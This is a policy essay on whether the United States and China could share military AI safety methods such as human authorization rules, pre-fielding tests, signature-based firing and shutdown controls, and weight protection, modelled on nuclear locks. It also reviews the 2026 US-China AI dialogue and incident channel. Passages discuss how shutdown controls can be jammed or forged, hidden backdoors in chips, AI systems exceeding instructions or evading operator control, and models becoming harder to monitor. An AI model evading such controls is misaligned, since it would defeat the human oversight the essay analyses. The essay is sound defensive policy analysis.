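|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorization of major strikes | General idea | Hardly | Hardly | A false pledge could mislead the other side |
| Testing before fielding | Equipment and training | Yes, if it includes ways to raise performance | Yes, if it includes results | Some, in joint tests |
| Authorization and shutdown controls | Component | Little | Yes, if it includes designs | Serious |
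| Protection of model weights | Equipment and training | Little | Yes, if it includes actual defences | Serious |

### A human decision before a nuclear strike

A rule that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons is the easiest of the four to share because it is a procedure, like the two-person rule, and a government can explain it in a speech. NSCAI recommended that the United States state such a rule publicly and press Russia and China to do the same. The country has since made it official policy, and Britain and France have adopted versions of it, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a simpler version in 2024. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus behind it.

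Besides stating the rule, a donor could explain when in the process a person must act and what that person should know before deciding. This would reveal little about the weapons.

No outsider can check whether a country keeps the rule. NSCAI accepted this but thought pledges could still help, because a government that trusts its rivals to keep people in charge has less reason to automate its own forces. This reasoning fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The commission called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in that game each side does better by automating no matter what the other does, so a pledge that nobody can check should change nothing.

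Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values restraint on both sides at 3, automating its own forces at 2 whatever its rival does, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If it believes the rival will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 3*p*, so it will hold back only if *p* is above two thirds. A pledge that raises its confidence from 60 to 70 per cent would change its decision, but a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would not. In this example, the pledge works only between governments that already trust each other a fair amount.

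Some leaders might prefer automation whatever their rivals do. NSCAI noted that leaders may trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and doubted that a political agreement could change this. Distrust of officers, which made locks attractive in the 1960s, could therefore lead a government to adopt the automation that this rule is meant to prevent.

The rule also doesn't cover the information a leader acts on. NSCAI thought AI should help with early warning, for example by comparing several sensors to weed out false detections. If that software falsely reported an attack and the president ordered a nuclear strike in response, the strike would still comply with the rule because a human authorized it.

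Extending the rule to other major strikes makes it much more complicated. NSCAI argued that once a person has approved an attack on a target or group of targets, a weapon can complete the remaining steps itself. It thought a weapon that spends a long time in a city may need fresh approval more often than one operating underwater or in space, where conditions change less. It opposed requiring a person to approve every lethal step, partly because commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more civilians. Two governments seeking a common rule would have to agree on which strikes count as major, how many targets one approval covers and how long it lasts. They would also have to negotiate over how they fight, which nuclear locks never required.

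### Testing a system before fielding it

Safety testing begins with principles that a government can publish. A 2012 Pentagon directive required senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It also required new tests after any change to the weapon's operating state. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) found that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent by 2021.

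More useful help would include software for running tests, and training for its users, comparable to the fences and guard training that Russia received. Some of this software is already public. Bucknall and colleagues mention Inspect, from Britain's AI safety institute, and Moonshot, from a Singaporean foundation. They think general tools like these probably reveal nothing sensitive about a country's own infrastructure.

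Test content is harder to share because, as RAND points out, an evaluation that measures how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train a model to carry them out. Test results are sensitive because they can expose weaknesses. If an American engineer revealed that a drone's software often fails to recognize vehicles in fog, Chinese commanders would know to wait for fog before moving their vehicles.

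The 1993 symposia between American and Russian weapons laboratories offer a way around this, because the engineers shared methods but not figures for their own warheads. American and Chinese engineers could likewise agree on how to test a target recognizer in fog, in smoke or against deliberate deception. Each side would run the tests on its own images and keep the scores to itself. The donor would not learn whether the recipient ran the tests, or whether a weapon that failed them went into service anyway.

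### Controls built into the weapon

The closest counterpart of a PAL is a control that blocks unauthorized use. It could use a digital signature system in which headquarters signs each order with a secret key, and the weapon carries a matching public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one. The order names the weapon, the area and a time limit. A separate chip closes the firing circuit only after verifying the signature. The chip also checks at each startup that the weapon is running the approved software. Someone who steals the weapon or changes its software would have to defeat or replace the chip before the weapon could fire.

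This stops a thief or a rogue officer, but not a drone that has a valid order and mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. A better model for limiting that danger is the environmental sensing device, which keeps a warhead from arming until it detects the conditions of a real flight. A simple circuit, separate from the AI, could keep a drone from firing outside a set area or after a set time. The drone might still hit the wrong target inside the area, but it could not start a battle in a neighboring country.

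Shutdown is harder, because the command has to reach a weapon that is already on its way. An enemy may be jamming the radio, and one reason to make a weapon autonomous is to let it work without a radio link. A timer needs no radio but may switch the weapon off in the middle of a mission. An enemy who learned to forge the shutdown signal could disable every weapon that responds to it. The Joint Chiefs objected that the first locks might reduce readiness, and that objection is stronger for a weapon that can be shut down remotely.

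These controls belong at the most intrusive level of assistance. A donor could explain the principle and perhaps the mistakes to avoid, but would withhold its chips, keys and code, and above all its defences against tampering. The recipient would have to build its own version. Chinese engineers probably already know the principle, since digital signatures are standard technology. They might learn more if they heard that the United States had fitted such controls to its own autonomous weapons and accepted the loss of readiness. In 2021 NSCAI was still asking for research on these controls.

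### Guarding model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Guarding them is like guarding stored warheads, and help with it would mostly consist of equipment standards and staff training.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common technical standards for securing weights while keeping their actual defences secret. Their examples include specifications for tamper-resistant hardware and ways for an outside party to confirm that protections are in place without seeing the weights. They cite a precedent in cryptography, where countries agreed on standards through the International Organization for Standardization but built their own secure systems. They warn that even work on standards must not reveal weaknesses in existing defences.

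Counting warheads can show that one has been stolen, but counting does not help protect a model's weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Once a developer has published the weights, a military can guard only the changes it makes to its own copy.

A more serious difficulty is that the rival may be the most likely thief. The United States did not want to steal the Russian warheads it helped guard, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies have strong reasons to want each other's military models. If American engineers helped China secure its model weights against criminals, they would also make the weights harder for American spies to copy, and Chinese officials would suspect that the advice included a deliberate flaw. The two governments share an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists, but this may support little more than published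 standards.

### Where the analogy fails

Making a military AI system more reliable often makes it a better weapon, whereas a lock adds nothing to a warhead's explosive yield. A drone that can distinguish ambulances from armoured vehicles kills fewer civilians and also wastes fewer missiles.

RAND describes several ways in which safety research can add to capability. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve both safety and capability directly. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. The method can instil whatever values the raters hold, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. Other safety research adds to capability later. Researchers who study the inner workings of models to check that they are safe have occasionally found ideas for building more efficient ones, which would particularly help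 Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

Reliability can also change where a military is willing to use AI. RAND fears that if software becomes safer but remains unreliable, Chinese commanders could put AI in systems where a failure might start a crisis. Critics raised the same worry about readiness over nuclear locks. In formal models of technology races, the risk from this wider use can outweigh the benefit of a small improvement.

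The objection does not apply equally to the four candidates. It is strongest against training methods and tests that show engineers how to raise performance. A rule about human authorization, a signature check, or a circuit that confines a drone to an area does not make a weapon more accurate. A donor that wanted something as harmless as a lock would do best to look at controls outside the AI model.

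Software is also easy to copy. The Pentagon knew exactly how much fence it had given Russia, but a Chinese engineer who received a testing program could install it across the armed forces in a day and pass it to another country the next. The American guidelines of 2003 separated Russian depots from piers, but a donor could not limit where a file was used in the same way. Copying also has an advantage. Russia could not afford to put up the fencing, whereas a recipient can install a program at little cost, though its engineers can delete it just as easily.

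The biggest difference is that no AI safety method is as settled as a coded lock. Anyone could check the basic function of the 1962 lock by entering a wrong code and seeing whether the weapon armed. With AI, even watching what a system does is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

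This finding matters most for general-purpose models that might plan operations or conduct cyberattacks. A narrow program that picks out tanks in photographs produces no written reasoning, but engineers cannot give firm guarantees for such programs either. Methods exist for proving mathematically that software meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues describe them as severely underdeveloped for machine learning and inadequate for open-ended, safety-critical uses.

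The American safety standard limits the chance of a nuclear detonation to one in a million for each credible accident. To establish by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a warhead meets this limit, an engineer would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Designers can avoid this by dividing up the problem. If two switches fail independently, and each fails once in a thousand accidents, both fail together only once in a million, and the engineer can test each switch with about three thousand trials. Nobody knows how to divide a large AI model into parts that fail independently in this way. Trials are also less informative for AI because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not think of.

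*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers compare their technology's dangers to those of nuclear weapons while using the supposed race with China to discard the safety thresholds of the nuclear era. If that is right, the United States should decide what standard its own military AI must meet before offering one to anyone else.

### What speaks for the analogy

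The self-interested reason for helping a rival applies well to military AI. NSCAI warned that AI weapons could cause unintended escalation if they malfunctioned, if they interacted in untested ways, or if people or machines misread the other side's actions. It added that the United States could not assume other countries would test their weapons properly. An American ship attacked by a faulty Chinese drone would be in as much danger as if Beijing had intended the attack.

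Rivals' autonomous weapons can interact with each other, which gives the two countries a reason to talk that has no close nuclear equivalent. A warhead fire in a depot is one country's accident, but two autonomous patrol boats may each behave sensibly in tests at home and still provoke each other into firing when they meet. Neither navy can fully test for this alone, because it does not have the other's software. The two could compare general rules without exchanging any code, such as how far apart the boats should stay and what they should do when they lose contact with headquarters.

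Simple concepts can still be shared without designs, as they were in the 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" of the locks with the Soviets, but the surviving accounts describe only general explanations. Military AI has similarly simple ideas, such as testing a weapon again after each software update, or keeping the circuit that limits where it can fire independent of the AI. These ideas take almost no effort to share and reveal almost nothing, because a competent engineer could work them out. A foreign military might not know, however, which of them the United States has adopted and at what cost.

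RAND partly accepts the argument that secrecy gains little because skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what Americans know. But it replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a good reason to keep a new training method secret, but hardly a reason to withhold a rule about retesting weapons after an update.

Help might also go in both directions, unlike in Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Russia had little reason to keep once it could pay for its own security. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, and RAND suggests that the United States could learn from how they work. These are civilian rules, and a military would be far more reluctant to report its failures. But two governments that can learn from each other may continue the exchange longer than a donor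 and a recipient would.

### The fear of hidden controls

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a kill switch. A similar suspicion has already arisen over American AI hardware unrelated to safety assistance. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the chip company Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a processor it sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over relevant documents.

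The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China. According to TRT World, the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia denied the allegation. "NVIDIA does not have 'backdoors' in our chips", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by CTV News, adding that nobody could access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

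The regulator's statement cited proposals and claims by Americans but no backdoor found in an H20. China may also have had commercial reasons to make buyers nervous about the H20, since its own companies were developing rivals to it. Still, the suspicion had some basis, because American politicians were openly asking for one of the features the regulator feared. Nvidia could not easily prove its denial either, because a modern processor has billions of transistors, and it is far easier to show that a function exists than to show that none is hidden.

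If Chinese officials worry about an American chip in a commercial data centre, they are very unlikely to accept one in the firing circuit of a drone. The dispute also creates a problem for verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safer subjects. Some proposals would have AI chips report how much computing they do, so that governments could check compliance with an agreement, but to the country buying them, such chips look much like tracking devices.

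Deception is also possible in the other direction. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a government that helps build a verification system could add a backdoor that lets it appear to comply while cheating. They suggest developing such systems in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw. They also mention devices that work independently of the AI chip, so each side would have to reveal less about its hardware. In the TOBOS project, American and Russian laboratories dealt with the same distrust by letting Russia build its own monitoring system while Americans helped test it. That approach would suit AI controls better than exporting finished systems.

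### Can a state certify its own AI safety?

A state that will not let a rival examine its weapons might still want to show that it tests them properly. If one of its drones then attacked a foreign ship by mistake, the other government would have more reason to believe the attack was unintended.

NSCAI offered the simplest kind of self-certification. It judged that Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable AI weapons, and that there was little evidence of equally rigorous procedures among America's competitors. It based the first judgement largely on published rules. A Chinese reader can check that these rules exist, but not that any particular weapon's development followed them. The commission wrote that the processes in Russia and China were secret, "if they exist at all". The absence of published Chinese rules is a reason for concern, but it does not show that Chinese engineers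 skip the tests.

Inspection would be more convincing, but NSCAI thought it impractical. To check whether a weapon was autonomous, foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to its code, which would reveal how to defeat the weapon. The commission was writing about a ban on such weapons, which is an arms limit. A government that only wants to show that it tested a weapon has less to prove. NSCAI recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments develop technology to give other countries confidence that an AI weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

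Cryptography is part of the answer. After testing a weapon's software, a state could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the software and test records and give only that to its rival. Any change to the files would change the fingerprint, so the state could not rewrite the records later without being caught. After an accident, it could reveal some of the records to show that it had tested the software and that the failure was unexpected. Bucknall and colleagues also point to research on audits whose results another party can verify, which might eventually let a state prove a test result without revealing the model.

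Such a proof would still leave large gaps. The rival could not tell whether the test was demanding without knowing what it involved, and a state could run ten tests and record only the one that went well. The rival also would not know whether the weapon contained the same software that had passed. The dispute over how to prove the origin of the plutonium in Russia's Mayak store raised a comparable problem.

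Governments also have reasons to mislead. A state would gladly tell an enemy that its weapon had passed reliability tests, but would keep quiet or lie if it had failed. The enemy may therefore dismiss a certificate as a boast. Reports of failures and what engineers did about them would be more believable because they are embarrassing, but they are also what a military least wants to disclose.

The two countries could start with a system that neither uses as a weapon, such as a simple civilian drone with published software. Each side's engineers would test it, produce a certificate and try to cheat the other's checks. The American and Russian laboratories did something similar when they exchanged container monitors and tested each other's equipment. If the method worked, each government could apply it to its own weapons and show the other only the certificate. The other would still have to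 trust that the weapons in the field ran the software that was tested.

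## How far have the United States and China gone in helping each other avoid military AI accidents?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. According to an American official, they had also agreed that people must stay in charge of major military actions. Neither country is publicly known to have given the other a safety technique or device for a military AI system. The American side expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced AI models, which would be closer to safety assistance than anything they have done so far.

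### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

In the first agreement, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that China's later statements on AI use similar language. The agreement left both militaries free to use AI in every step leading up to that decision. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the agreement an important point of convergence, but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

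Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House announced afterwards, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports only that the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue between governments. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought two months after the summit that binding agreements with strong enforcement were probably not possible yet. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, also discussed newly announced channels for dialogue and considered their promise uncertain. Some news aggregators instead describe a signed "AI safety pact" from the summit, along with a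 Geneva framework. The specialists may have missed a minor document, but they could hardly have missed a pact between the two presidents.

In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Xi then visited Washington, where he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

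Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet on the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which listed an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the next day. Earlier on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

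The two governments described these commitments in nearly the same words but under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American version alongside the Chinese State Council's, which announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in itself, but if the governments could not settle on a name, they may find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

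ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but officers could use its arrangements to explain a stray drone.

### What happened in Shenzhen

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He was speaking to an audience in New York on 10 November, nine days before the next Trump-Xi meeting.

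Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), are the main evidence for an understanding about military AI.

The Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, but it does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), by 杨 and 王, does not mention them either. In it, Trump lists farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for cooperation.

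Bessent's account is nevertheless believable, because the commitment he described is close to what Chinese diplomats already say. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. It is less certain that Xi accepted Bessent's wording, and Bessent gave more than one version. In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that a human must be involved before any major operation begins. A rule about *any* military decision would cover a missile battery that picks its own targets, but a rule about major operations might not, since a person could order the operation and leave every later choice to machines.

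The September agreement had also scheduled a round of the AI dialogue for November, but the accounts of Shenzhen do not make clear whether it took place.

### How these steps compare with the nuclear ones

| Step | Kind | Closest nuclear precedent | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Declaration | The 1971 pledge to guard against unauthorized use | Both presidents endorsed it |
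| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Talks | Working groups on accidents during SALT | Both governments confirmed it |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Communication channel | The 1963 hot line and the 1971 duty to notify | Both governments confirmed it, without public rules for its use |
| Memorandum on military crises, September 2026 | Communication channel | The 1963 hot line | China announced a plan to sign it |
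| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Shared knowledge | The laboratory symposia of 1993 | Bessent expected it |
| Human role in major military actions, November 2026 | Declaration | No close one | Bessent announced it |

None of these steps involves shared technology. Only the exchange of testing practices would give engineers knowledge they could use, and Bessent described it as covering models "before their release", which suggests commercial systems rather than the software in a missile or a drone. Better testing of commercial systems could still prevent a military accident caused by one that an army later adopted, or by one that attacked a foreign network by itself.

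The steps also leave each country free to build whatever AI it likes. Lonergan writes that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and that they have no enforcement or verification. The two declarations are a partial exception, because they restrict how a military may use AI. Read strictly, the 2024 statement rules out only machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, so a government that never wanted such a machine gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

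Lonergan therefore thinks it is more useful to judge the September measures as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals be more open and communicate with each other, in the hope of keeping an accident from escalating. This seems right, and it means that the lack of limits is not a failure, though the measures would fail if nobody used them in an emergency.

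### Who would answer an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical of the steps so far. Suppose an American AI system defending a military network traces an intrusion to a Chinese server and disables it, and the server turns out to support China's nuclear forces. Chinese commanders might have only minutes to decide whether the United States had begun an attack. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed a dedicated military hotline for cases like this, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

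The September channel may not be that hotline. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The 1971 accidents agreement at least specified some events that required a call. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. It also reported that Bessent wanted warnings about serious incidents involving a country's "models", a term that might exclude an autonomous patrol boat running much simpler software.

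Even a clear message may not be convincing, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim it was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim of an intrusion thinks accident and attack equally likely. If the other government always reports a real accident, and falsely claims one after half of its deliberate attacks, its message raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 67 per cent. If it instead claims an accident after every attack, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

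A message saying that an attack was an accident can be more believable if it arrives before the target has noticed anything, because a government rarely wants to draw attention to a secret operation. If a government would send such an early message after every accident but after only one in twenty deliberate attacks, receiving one raises the probability of an accident to about 95 per cent. The channel would therefore be most useful if each side reported accidents before the other discovered them. But a military that has lost control of an AI system may find out after its rival does, and by reporting early it would reveal a weakness that the rival might never have noticed.

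Officials in Beijing also might not answer a call. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. An exchange between automated systems could be over within seconds, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that officials in China avoid communicating with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

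Jiang's category of incidents "still under investigation" suggests a partial remedy. The two governments could agree in advance on a short first message that admits no fault and promises more information by a set time. Chinese leaders would have to approve the wording only once. A duty officer could then send it without asking anyone, if given the authority, though a system that punishes initiative may not grant it. The message might keep commanders from joining a fight between two machines, but it would not stop the machines.

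Another difficulty is that the officials who negotiated the channel deal mainly with money and trade. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department formally covers AI as well as nuclear weapons. Washington divides AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Bessent's closeness to Trump may have helped get the channel agreed, but running it during a military emergency is a different job, and the planned memorandum between the two militaries may matter more for that.

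### What counts as human control?

In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published proposals that went well beyond a hotline. Each wrote from their own country's perspective in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an expert dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

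Sisson argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

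These proposals close a gap in the 2024 statement, which covers the decision to fire nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that blinds a country's nuclear command could push its leaders towards firing first. Everyone in the chain of command might then decide freely, but in response to something a machine did.

Sisson's rule lets both militaries keep the ability to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command, provided a person decides when to use it. A government that wants to keep its cyber weapons would give up little by agreeing, so the rule is easier to accept than a ban. But it does not forbid deliberate attacks, which would be at least as dangerous as accidental ones.

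The rule could also make the remaining accidents look deliberate. The more firmly each country believes that the other lets only people start these attacks, the more likely it is to conclude that someone ordered any attack it suffers. This is a good reason to adopt the rule together with the hotline, which the countries could use to explain accidents, but hardly a reason to reject the rule if it makes accidents much rarer.

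Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same words to justify very different levels of autonomy. Bessent's statement after Shenzhen that a human must be "involved" has this problem. It could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who approves fifty at a time from a list. Unless the governments specify which they mean, either could keep its promise while doing something the other thought it had ruled out.

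A useful definition would cover at least what the person must know, how long they have to decide and whether they can still stop the attack afterwards. The two militaries would probably resist giving exact answers, because an enemy that knows how long a decision takes can try to act faster. They could more easily start with a few extreme cases that both consider unacceptable, such as a system that attacks a nuclear command centre without human approval.

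### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan proposes an approach that relies less on diplomacy, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country works on safety because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions happen inside each country. Talks are meant to help both sides get better at building AI safely and to let each see some of what the other is doing.

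The two countries would share only selected information. Officials might warn each other about emerging threats, or compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade a human operator's control. Officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, and non-governmental experts would meet to discuss the rest. American researchers have more experience with the technical safety of frontier models. China has spent four years building detailed rules for registering and testing AI systems, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from its methods without copying its censorship.

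This proposal is closer to safety assistance without arms limits than the others are. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. He also wants to keep the talks from becoming a bargain in which China does more on safety in exchange for looser US restrictions on chip exports. He argues that a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will do the work half-heartedly, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only such a bargain.

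That advice is sound for safety research, which needs people who want it to succeed. A hotline may not need such enthusiasm, because a government that sets one up for the wrong reasons can still answer it. The present arrangement also makes bargaining hard to avoid, since Bessent and He discussed AI during trade talks.

The second purpose, mutual awareness, does not depend on believing what the other side says. Americans cannot simply accept Chinese officials' claims to take a danger very seriously, but Sheehan thinks a long conversation often reveals whether officials have put real thought into a risk. He wants each side to be confident that the other understands the risks, whatever its intentions. Without any information, leaders would assume their rival was neglecting safety to win the race, and might neglect it themselves.

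His argument here is plausible, but a dialogue shows only what its participants understand. A well-informed Chinese or American scientist may have no influence over the officer who decides whether to field a weapon. Sheehan is also writing about AI in general. Militaries would share much less than companies or civilian regulators, so his approach is likely to make the most progress on systems least directly involved in a war.

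### The case for slowing down

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued for pacing the development of frontier AI. Pacing would add restraint to the talks, making it closer to an arms limit than to safety assistance.

Sheehan gives one of the best reasons to consider it, although he does not propose it. He writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful, and are racing against the models they are building. If that is right, sharing knowledge may not be enough, and extra time would help more than another exchange of test methods.

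But restraint runs into the problems that safety assistance avoids. Each country would need to know that the other was slowing down, and the country that was behind might see any shared limit as a way to keep it behind. China has long had the same reason to refuse nuclear limits, since it has far fewer warheads than the United States. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

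Slowing frontier AI development would also leave some military dangers in place. A limit on the most powerful models would not cover a small program that steers a drone, and it might not stop an army from using an existing model carelessly. A rule about human control or a hotline could help in those cases even if frontier development slowed. The two approaches are therefore not really alternatives, but only the second, which is less demanding, has any support from both governments at present.

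### Objections in Washington

The most common American worry is that talks will leak technology. Sheehan acknowledges that explaining how to test a model for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to build that ability, but he says officials should favour techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. When a technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides can move to broader questions about how to organize testing.

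His example is persuasive if the rival keeps using the model as before. But if "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk per use, the benefit disappears once the military uses the model a third more often. The 2 per cent may matter less than the confidence that comes with the 25 per cent gain in safety. This is the old argument about locks and readiness, and it applies most strongly to help with systems that a military has so far been too cautious to deploy.

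The objection barely applies to the steps the two governments have confirmed, since neither a declaration about human control nor a phone number reveals any technique. It will become serious only if officials begin the exchange on testing that Bessent expects. By then, the United States may also have something to gain. Sheehan considers its lead in testing far from guaranteed and thinks the next breakthrough may come from China.

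Talks can also yield intelligence. This objection is harder to answer, because the awareness Sheehan wants is itself a kind of intelligence. He describes what each side learns as data for predicting what the other might do. A question about how to test an autonomous system may reveal that the questioner has one, and a delegation's silence on a subject may also be revealing. The usual reply is that both sides learn and each controls what its delegates say. That works for prepared statements but less well for the open technical conversations that would do the most good. Talks also carry a political risk. The 1999 espionage scandal ended the American laboratories' contacts with China, even though those contacts had some value for safety.

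Finally, leaders may use the talks to reassure voters who worry about AI while continuing an unrestrained build-up. The timing of events in November gives critics some reason to suspect this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has similar ambitions. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and its state security minister wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle".

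Bessent answered that a rule about human involvement has "nothing to do with competition". He is right in the sense that two countries can race to build AI and still want to avoid a war neither intends. The build-up was also well under way before the talks, so it is hard to argue that the talks caused it. The objection would be stronger if either government used the talks to justify refusing a more demanding agreement that was otherwise achievable. Trump opposes new guardrails, so no such agreement appears achievable.

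### Suspicion in Beijing

Some in China see American concern about AI safety as a way to hold their country back. The Chinese government says safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Asia Times (2026) reported that when plans for an official AI dialogue became public in July, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected the United States to tighten its controls further.

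The prediction about controls came true in November. That does not show that safety was the pretext, because American officials openly say they restrict chips to stay ahead and so have little need for another excuse. But a Chinese official has to deal with the chip restrictions and the safety proposals at the same time, and the American who wants to exchange testing methods also goes on television to defend the restrictions. If he recommends a test that takes months to run, his Chinese counterpart may reasonably wonder whether it is meant to make the model safer or to delay it.

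Sheehan's rule against bargaining over chips in the dialogue addresses part of this concern. It would keep the safety talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but China would have to cooperate on safety while the United States kept the restrictions that make China suspicious. He would reply that China should do the safety work for its own sake. That is easier to accept if both countries give advice and neither has to adopt it, which is also how he would run the talks.

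Some Chinese opinion is more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation with the United States promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
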